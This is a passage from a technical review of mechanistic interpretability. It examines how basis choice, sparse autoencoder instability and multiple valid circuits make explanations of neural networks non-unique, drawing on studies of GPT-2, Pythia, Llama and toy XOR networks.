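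Pairing x1 with the difference d = x2 − x1 has the opposite effect. In this basis, g = max(0, 2a + d − 1). Because d is 0 at both (1,1) and the baseline, x1 gets all the credit. The table shows the credit that integrated gradients assigns to x1 at (1,1) for these three bases and the three baselines used earlier.

| Baseline (x1, x2) | Partner is x2 | Partner is x1 + x2 | Partner is x2 − x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
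| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In every cell, the two credits add up to 1. In the bottom right cell, x1 gets 2 and the difference gets −1.

This is because each component of a gradient measures the effect of changing one coordinate while the others stay fixed. If x2 stays fixed, raising x1 raises the sum and can switch the unit on. If the sum stays fixed, raising x1 means lowering x2 by the same amount, and g does not change. We therefore can't say how much x1 contributed without specifying what stays fixed while x1 varies.

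The table also shows that the effect of the basis depends on the baseline, and vice versa. With the baseline (1,0), the basis makes no difference to x1's credit, because x1 is the same in the baseline and the case. With the baseline (0,1), the credit can be 0, 1 or 2, depending on the basis. When x1 + x2 is the partner, x1 gets no credit from any of the three baselines, but when x2 is the partner, x1's credit depends heavily on the baseline. A researcher who checks that a result holds for several baselines has therefore checked it only in the basis she used.

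Ablation has the same problem. Setting x1 to 0 gives the ordinary input (0,1) if x2 is kept at 1, but gives (0,2), which never occurs, if x1 + x2 is kept at 2. This makes scores for single coordinates of the residual stream hard to interpret, because an equivalent rotated model would have different scores. Replacing an attention head's entire output to the stream avoids this problem, because the output and its replacement rotate together.

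### Do separately trained networks share axes?

A nonlinearity can make the units special without making them the same in every network. Brown and colleagues tested both points. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the values in one layer just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not learn to undo the rotation, as they should have if the basis did not matter, and accuracy fell considerably. When the researchers did this to one layer after another, accuracy fell about as much as if they had never trained those layers.

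Yet separately trained networks did not learn the same units. Brown and colleagues matched each unit in one network with a unit in another to maximize the correlations. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Some bases are much better than a random one, but there are apparently many good ones.

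Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their score also matches units by correlation, but allows partial matches so that it can compare networks of different sizes. When they gradually rotated one network's activations, its match with the other steadily worsened, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture, or training images. They conclude that networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes.

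The two results are compatible because they use different baselines, and units can match better than random directions do while still matching rather poorly. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones, while Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with rotated copies of itself.

Neither study shows why activity should line up with the units. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function causes the alignment by building functions that favour directions other than the units. He swept a narrow cone through the activation space and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it at each angle. In small networks trained to reproduce images, the vectors clustered around the directions that the function favoured, or directly opposite them, and not around the units when the function favoured other directions.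 Untrained networks showed no clustering. Bird trained with gradient descent, so Adam was not responsible. The experiment is good evidence that a nonlinearity can cause alignment, though these networks were far smaller than a language model.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network do its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, they trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They rewarded some for matching the axes of a reference network and penalised others for matching them. The rewarded networks were significantly more accurate whichever layer the researchers chose, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

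This fits the idea that some axes suit the task better than others, but there are other possible explanations. The matching score also depends on what information the whole layer carries, so the penalty may have driven networks away from useful information as well as useful axes. And a network that copies a good solution may do well even if many other good solutions exist.

### When linear similarity forces units to match

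In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions there is little room for other solutions. They define two ways networks can agree at a layer, both using the values just before the nonlinearity. Networks A and B are weakly aligned if a matrix multiplication and a constant shift turn A's activation vectors into B's for every input in the task, without losing information. They are strongly aligned if A's units also match B's one to one, up to rescaling. A rotated copy of a layer is weakly aligned with the original, but usually not strongly.

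Their weak-strong equivalence theorem shows that if networks A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of A matches its own unit in B. A ReLU unit is used if its value before the ReLU crosses zero over the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output some weight. A unit that never goes below zero, for instance, is not used, because ReLU has no effect on it and the network could do without that nonlinearity.

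The theorem also connects the match to the difficulty of the task:

Share of A's units that match ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units that a network of that design can use and still do the task to the required standard. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires using at least 80 of them, at least 80% of the units must match. For an easy task, m is small, so the theorem guarantees a match for only a small share of the units.

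The proof for ReLU relies on the bend in each unit's response. Suppose A's units have the values z1 and z2 before the nonlinearity, while B's have the rotated values (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer. After ReLU, A's activity bends along the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, while B's bends along the diagonals z1 = −z2 and z1 = z2. Each network's next layer bends along the same lines as the layer before it, provided that it uses both units. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant cannot create or move a bend, so no such operation turns A's next layer into B's. If two networks are weakly aligned at the next layer too, their bends must therefore coincide. Two units that bend in the same place have values that are multiples of each other, so they match.

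The multiple may be negative, because z1 and −z1 both bend at zero. A unit active for French in one network could therefore match a unit active for English in the other.

All this assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at both layers. A second set of results, the zippering theorems, assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared, and the proof works backwards from there. The activity that the networks share at one layer can be written as a weighted sum of A's units in the layer before, and also as a weighted sum of B's. If both layers are minimal, which roughly means that no unit's contribution can be made up from the others, the two sums can almost never be equal unless they contain the same units. The earlier layer must therefore match, and the same argument then applies to the layer before it. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible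 weights, though training does not choose weights evenly from that space. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. As the errors in weak alignment shrink to zero, so does the mismatch between the units that the task requires. How small the errors must be for a close match depends on constants that nobody has yet calculated for standard networks. In the approximate zippering theorem, these constants multiply from layer to layer. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000, and the theorem would guarantee little about the earliest layers unless the networks agreed almost perfectly at the end.

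Some experimental evidence supports this picture. Yamins and Nayebi discuss an earlier comparison of image classifiers trained from different random starting points. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, diverged after it, and converged again at the next layer. If the nonlinearities had been irrelevant to the task, there would have been no reason for the networks to diverge.

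### Do language models meet the conditions?

Whether predicting text is hard in the theorem's sense depends on how many units in a given layer it forces a model to use. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the difficulty of the task should be compared with the width of a layer rather than with the billions of parameters in a large language model, because a model can have many redundant parameters and still use most of its units. They also point out that larger models continue to predict text better when trained on more data, so the extra capacity must be useful.

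This makes it plausible that m is a substantial fraction of d, but it does not measure m. A wider layer can improve predictions even if a narrower one could have done almost as well. Researchers can often prune many units from trained networks with little loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 also show that language models contain some redundancy, though attention heads are not the units the theorem counts. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by pruning layers or retraining narrower ones. Until someone does this for a large language model, we cannot use the theorem to predict what share of that model's units should recur in another.

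The evidence on weak alignment in language models is mixed too. According to Yamins and Nayebi's review, layers at the same relative depth in different models tend to have similar activity, but the similarity also depends on the models' design and training. One study they cite found that models could have similar representations overall while their individual neurons differed. That need not contradict the theorem, because the similarity was only approximate and some neurons may have been unused. But in practice, similar overall activity is not enough to conclude that two language models have the same units.

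The theorem also applies only to some parts of a transformer. Yamins and Nayebi extend it to the units inside MLP blocks and, with some qualifications, to attention heads. It does not hold for the residual stream, which can be rotated freely, so two models can be weakly aligned at every layer and still have completely different coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi think this is why another team, which looked in the residual stream, found little sign of shared axes in vision transformers. Rotating W_Q and W_K together also leaves an attention head's behaviour unchanged, so the theorem can match whole heads but not the coordinates inside them.

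The proofs cover ReLU and a smooth version of it called softplus. Many language models use other smooth functions, such as GeLU, and Yamins and Nayebi expect the argument to apply to these too.

### Privileged and meaningful

Even when a network clearly has a privileged basis, the basis directions need not represent anything a person would recognise. For example, Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates in the residual stream were large whatever text the model was reading. They suspect that these coordinates are a by-product of Adam and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. However, Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates. Both could be right if Adam favours certain coordinates and the model then uses them to represent things.

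There is a better case for treating the units of a ReLU layer as the network's own basis, because the network's computation depends on them. Bird found a few units that responded to a single recognisable category. But Khosla and Williams, who argue that units matter, accept that most hidden units have no meaning that anyone has identified, even though networks need them to perform well. A unit can be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, even if the network uses it, it cannot be rotated away, and it recurs in every network trained on the task.

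The theorem would not settle what the toy unit g detects either. Suppose every network that solves a task must contain a unit that bends where x1 + x2 = 1. Researchers would then know that this unit is a real part of the solution and that splitting it into other directions would misdescribe how the network works. They would still have to decide whether it stands for "both inputs" or, with 0 read as "true", for "at least one". A privileged basis helps to identify the vehicles, but researchers can find the same vehicle in two networks without knowing its content.

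A privileged basis cannot give each feature its own axis if a layer encodes more features than it has units. The nonlinearity still makes the units a privileged basis, but a researcher who wants to list the features has to look for more directions than there are units, such as those in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

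## Do sparse autoencoders recover one set of features?

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding more directions in a layer than it has units. They learn these directions from data, and two autoencoders trained on the same data often differ in many of the directions they learn.

### How three features fit into two units

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two units can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). A later layer can read off each feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so all three readings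 are correct.

When the first two features are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the measured value of each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. Superposition also makes units polysemantic, as with the first unit here, which responds to all three features.

Larger layers have room for many more directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in a 768-dimensional space, it is typically within about 0.04 of 0, so thousands of directions can coexist with little interference between any two.

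### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. From an activation vector x, a typical version computes

f = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The encoder (the first line) subtracts a vector b and computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary. The sparsity rule σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder (the second line) multiplies each direction, a column of W_dec, by its strength, adds up the results and puts b back. Training minimises the loss

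‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

averaged over the activation vectors from a large collection of text.

Sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity in several ways. ReLU autoencoders set negative strengths to zero and penalise the sum of the rest. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest strengths and need no penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each direction.

The subtracted vector b is a baseline, because the dictionary only has to describe how activation vectors differ from it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) starts b at the geometric median, a central point of the data, and then adjusts it during training. The training text also serves as a reference distribution, since it determines which activation vectors the dictionary has to describe well.

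The choice of b can change the list of features. Take the earlier coordinates for language (French +1, English −1) and style (formal +1, casual −1), with all four combinations equally common. Because strengths cannot be negative under the rules above, a dictionary of separate language and style features needs four directions if b is the average: French, English, formal and casual. If b is the vector for casual English, it needs only two, French and formal. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, and in each the strengths add up to 2 on average, so the ReLU loss is the same for both.

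Dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the random seed, which sets the initial weights, all affect the basis. Researchers may have reasons for choosing a particular size or rule, but the choice of seed is arbitrary.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Since a dictionary has no natural order, they paired the directions in two dictionaries one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder's weights and the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7.

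Two dictionaries of 131,000 directions trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 directions trained on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Most pairs of features were either very similar or nearly unrelated, so a strict matching threshold does not fully explain the low figures. When nine dictionaries were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the directions in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

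At least some of the unmatched directions were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model identified which texts activated the direction with 86.5% accuracy. The direction's partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

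The sparsity rule had a large effect on overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones, even with the same number of active directions. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced overlap, while longer training increased it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. For each direction an autoencoder learned, they counted how many of the other autoencoders contained a close match. They compared only decoder directions, so their percentages cannot be compared with Paulo and Belrose's. The table gives results for several sparsity rules, all from autoencoders with 16,384 directions.

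| Sparsity rule | Active directions per input | Variance explained | Matched in at least 95% of other runs | Matched in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries are the most stable and reconstruct the activations worst. Poor reconstruction does not fully account for their stability, because the second ReLU dictionary is considerably more stable than the smaller TopK one, though both explain about the same amount of variance.

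### Larger dictionaries do not settle down

Better training might one day remove the differences between seeds, but training is less likely to explain the differences between sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain every feature, with none made up of simpler ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes an experiment in which directions from larger ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 were inserted into smaller ones. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions. Directions unlike anything in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary of 768 did not. Directions that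 resembled existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Some of these resembled several directions in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations.

The sparsity rule can favour such combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six directions needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine can give each coloured shape its own direction, so it needs only one. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the ReLU penalty for each object is 2 with the six-direction dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, with the nine-direction one. Both reconstruct the objects perfectly, so training favours the nine combinations even if the network handles colour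 and shape separately.

To look for combinations in one of their real dictionaries, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on its 49,152 directions. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four pieces from a list of 2,304. For example, the pieces of the Albert Einstein direction included ones for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the directions in a dictionary of 3,072 trained on GPT-2 itself.

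These sums explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein direction may also contain something specific to Einstein. But the experiment is good evidence that many directions in a large dictionary are not basic units, and the insertion test shows that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are uncertain whether basic units exist.

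### When is a sparse description unique?

Mathematicians studied a cleaner version of this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. Suppose a vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most m directions from a known dictionary D. The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, meaning a set in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, explain, the description is unique if

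spark(D) > 2m

To see why, suppose two different sums of at most m directions gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that equals zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

Let "blue" be (1, 0), "square" (0, 1) and "blue square" (0.71, 0.71). Any two of these directions are linearly independent, but all three are not, so the spark is 3. Every description is unique if only one direction may be active, but if two may be active, the vector (1, 1) can be described as either "blue" plus "square" or 1.41 times "blue square".

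Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers often use the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. Any p directions are independent if μ(p − 1) < 1, so a description with at most m directions is unique if

μ(2m − 1) < 1

In the example μ is 0.71, so this condition holds for m = 1 but not for m = 2. (Wang and colleagues print a looser condition, μ(m − 1) < 1, but the example satisfies it for m = 2 and still allows two descriptions.)

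Dictionaries like those of Gerasimov and colleagues cannot pass the coherence test. With 64 active directions, the test requires μ to be below 1/127, or about 0.008, but in any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute similarity of at least 0.035. The descriptions may still be unique, because passing the test is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

The spark condition is easier to meet, but it also has a limit. In a space of 512 dimensions, any 513 directions are dependent, so the spark cannot exceed 513. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on a model with 512 dimensions. About 64% of directions had a match in both other runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% did at k = 256, where the condition requires the largest possible spark. That requirement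 may partly explain the drop, but training had probably failed in other ways too, since only 21% of the directions at k = 256 fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

A dictionary that contains a direction and its opposite violates both conditions. The two add up to zero, so the dictionary has a spark of 2 and a coherence of 1. In the earlier example, three steps towards French give the same vector as five steps towards French and two towards English. Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs, because most sparsity rules forbid negative strengths.

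Even two encoders that use the same dictionary can activate different directions on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, they can do this while reconstructing the data equally well. This can happen when two pairs of directions span the same plane.

### Two attempts to restore stability

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of equally good dictionaries by ordering the directions. Their autoencoder has to reconstruct each vector from the first direction alone, then from the first two, and so on, so the most useful directions tend to come first. In artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder. The similarity between directions learned with different random seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

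They also present a theorem that this objective recovers the true features exactly under the spark condition, but this cannot hold in general. Suppose two equally common features never occur together, and their directions are 30 degrees apart. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs every input with a squared error of about 0.07. With the true directions, the error is 1 on half the inputs when only the first direction is available, and zero on all inputs when both are. Weighting these two cases equally gives an average error of 0.25, so the blended direction scores better on the objective.

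Results on language models were mixed. In Gemma-2 2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 directions, the early directions became more stable, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than with an earlier method that uses only a few cut-off points. In Pythia-70M, training one dictionary on a different general text collection lowered the similarity by a further 0.1 to 0.2. Starting both dictionaries from the same seed raised the similarity to about 0.8, but the later directions seem to have barely moved from their initial values, so much of that agreement may have existed before training.

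Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK autoencoder. They allowed negative strengths, so one direction can cover both French and English. They added a penalty that pushes directions that are active together towards right angles. They also replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. They prove that two runs must nearly agree if reconstruction is accurate enough, directions that are active together are close enough to perpendicular, and the data are varied enough.

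The table gives the results after each added change. Overlap is the number of matched directions active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Right-angle penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
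| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly stable. On Pythia-160M, all of the improvement in overlap comes from allowing negative strengths, and the later changes reduce the overlap again. The features from the version that reconstructs best overlap slightly less between runs than those from plain TopK, although by another measure their strengths differ less. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possible explanation is that real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, whereas the artificial data were built to be.

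### Do circuits need a learned basis?

This variability raises the question of how much learned dictionaries improve on the network's own units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should, for example, continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". For each basis, they built circuits from the parts with the highest attribution, then measured faithfulness under mean ablation and ran the knockout test.

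Earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP blocks as the "neurons", but these outputs are written in the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the units inside the blocks, just after the nonlinearity, where the basis is privileged. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

With integrated gradients, autoencoder circuits were still somewhat smaller than unit circuits. The difference disappeared with RelP, an attribution method that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation suited to the input. About 200 units then reproduced the behaviour almost completely. The comparison between bases therefore depended on the attribution method. The main experiments covered only one simple kind of task, though results from two Gemma models also supported the finding.

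Arora and colleagues then traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important units, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

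Finding a small circuit therefore doesn't require a learned basis, at least for subject–verb agreement, though a learned basis might still make circuits easier to understand. The researchers chose the 23 units because their descriptions made sense, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### An imperfect instrument, or no fixed set?

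One reading of these results is that the network has a fixed set of features and autoencoders find it imperfectly. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so training runs with different seeds may stop at different ones. The directions that recur also seem to matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable directions harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the fraction of stable directions fell sharply. The recurring directions therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, not just artifacts of the autoencoder.

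The second reading is that no single set exists. Some features may need several dimensions. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 directions arranged the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and no pair of axes in that plane is more correct than another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that an autoencoder captures such a concept well when a small, fixed group of directions spans the space containing it. On this view, the plane may be a property of the network even though the individual directions are not. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that most structure in one layer of Qwen 3.5 has very few dimensions, though some forms more complicated shapes.

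Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. Unstable directions rarely recur individually, but the spaces they span are similar from seed to seed. In an artificial example with 20 of 100 features confined to a plane, autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while directions for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions fill the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, and a shared space that large does not show which small groups of directions can replace one another.

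This explanation also seems not to apply to the directions that do recur. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched directions might be different features that lie close together. Matched directions fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64, while the next-best matches had correlations of at most 0.03.

But stability across seeds does not show that a fixed set of features exists. In the example of the coloured shapes, every seed might find the same six directions in a small dictionary and the same nine in a large one. Both dictionaries would be stable, but we still wouldn't know whether the network has a "blue square" feature. The ReLU dictionaries are stable across seeds but still change with size.

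The evidence therefore favours a mixed answer. Some directions recur too reliably, and matter too much, to be artefacts of the method, while others may be arbitrary axes in a space that the network does use. There is much less support for a complete list of basic features, because the level of detail changes with the dictionary and the loss doesn't determine which level is the network's own. The loss depends on how accurately and sparsely the dictionary describes one layer's activity, not on whether later layers respond to "blue" in the same way for squares and circles, which would be a reason to count colour as a separate feature.

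## If baseline and basis are fixed, is the explanation then unique?

Even when researchers describe a network by its own units and remove parts in one fixed way, more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. If the network is small enough, they can list every explanation that passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks with a handful of units and almost always found more than one, often thousands.

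### Two ways to look for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm plus a claim about where in the network it runs. Researchers can look for either the algorithm or its location first.

Some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. They judge it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network. To interpret the circuit, they choose a threshold for each unit, read activity on one side of it as 1 and on the other as 0, and label the unit with a logical operation such as AND. The labels are consistent if they always match what the units do.

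Others propose an algorithm first and then look for units that could hold its intermediate results. They run the network on one input, the base, while giving the chosen units the values they take on another input, the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The score is

Interchange intervention accuracy = share of (base, source) pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output

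This is patching, applied to the network and the algorithm in parallel.

A small example shows what these tests can and cannot settle. The function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. It can be computed with the unit g from earlier sections and one more unit, h:

h = x1 + x2

g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h − 2g

If any value above 0.5 counts as on, h is on when at least one input is on, and g is on when both are. The output is on when h is on and g is off, so the network seems to compute "at least one, but not both".

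However, no input turns g on while h is off, so "h but not g" and "exactly one of h and g" both describe the last step correctly on every input. They differ when h is swapped between inputs. If the network runs on (1,1) but h is taken from (0,0), then h is 0, g is 1 and the output is −2, which counts as off. Under "exactly one of h and g", it should be on. Across swaps of h, the first label matches all 16 pairs of inputs and the second only 15. Some of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues list for a single circuit also differ only on a combination of values that no input produces.

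A perfect interchange score doesn't guarantee uniqueness either. Another algorithm counts how many inputs are on and checks whether the count is 1. It also scores 16 out of 16 if h and g are taken together to represent the count, because replacing both units' values with those from the source input makes the network produce the source's output. Here the two algorithms are arguably the same process described at different levels of detail, but we can't tell that from the score.

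### Counting the explanations

For their main example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They tried every possible circuit, deleting all the other units and connections, and found 85 with no errors. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from the algorithm, they tried only two candidates and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each candidate. ("Minimal" leaves out any mapping that another perfect mapping merely extends.)

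Renaming 0 and 1 does not account for these numbers, because the researchers did not count relabelled versions separately. The tests did rule out most candidate formulas in another XOR network, where only four of 56 had a valid mapping.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

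Training on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three units per hidden layer, the number fell as the networks had to compute more logic gates at once, from one up to four, and did not change significantly beyond four. This resembles Yamins and Nayebi's result that a harder task forces more of the units in two networks to match, presumably because the network has less spare capacity.

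A language model has far more units than these networks and performs far more tasks, so the two trends have opposite effects. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

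These totals can overstate the number of rival theories. A circuit with zero error may just be another such circuit with an added connection that makes no difference. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, although a network might run it in both places.

### Spare parts and rival stories

Suppose a network contains two copies of g, and its output is on if their sum exceeds 0.5. Each copy is a perfect circuit for "both inputs are on". The two circuits are redundant, and a complete explanation would mention both. By contrast, "h but not g" and "exactly one of h and g" are rival accounts of what one output unit does. Researchers often find several circuits for one task in language models, and it takes some care to work out whether the circuits are redundant or are rival explanations.

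Yavuz's first study concerned neurons that seemed to encode capital cities, and his second tested two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with the values they took when the model was asked only who the main character is. This usually made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar", while patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, looking for two that shared no neurons and each changed the answer.

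| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two disjoint subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A simple sum can also produce this pattern, even though it looks like redundancy. If the right answer leads by 3 and patching any of four neurons lowers the lead by 2, then patching any two changes the answer, so the four split into two disjoint pairs that each suffice. If the lead is 5, three neurons are needed, and any two groups of three must overlap. In both cases, all four neurons contribute to a single total.

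Yavuz's data fit this account fairly well. Adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted most of the differences between subsets, although the combined effects were somewhat smaller than the sums. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is only suggestive. He also identified the disjoint subsets from the model's scores and did not check what it then wrote.

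In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits that choose the right name in the indirect object task when every connection outside the circuit is set to zero. They penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits were 100% accurate, yet of the 2,351 connections in at least one of them, only 96 (4.1%) were in both. Over 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

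Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike GPT-2's backup heads, these alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. But the searches show only that each circuit can produce the right name when almost everything else is set to zero. A search over tens of thousands of connections might find circuits that produce the right name but that the intact model hardly uses.

The overlap figure may also exaggerate how different the circuits are. The connections shared across circuits gave the right name more than 90% of the time, even when cut down to 11. Three of them reached 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three, their method found no accurate circuit for the whole task. It did find good circuits for each of the two word orders separately, so the three are not strictly indispensable. Still, if a few connections account for most of the accuracy and hundreds of others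 vary from search to search, low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different circuits compute different things. They used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and should produce D. They made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and one with a mixture. They ran three searches for each version in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

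The circuits showed some signs of specialising by frequency. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. But connections found for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band, and only 1% to 2% of these connections turned up in all three searches for it.

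Repeated searches within a band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three searches, yet each circuit did about as well on the data used for another search as on its own. Connections shared by at least three of the five versions recovered 99% or more of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. In the largest model, the connections shared by all five kept only 14% of the accuracy.

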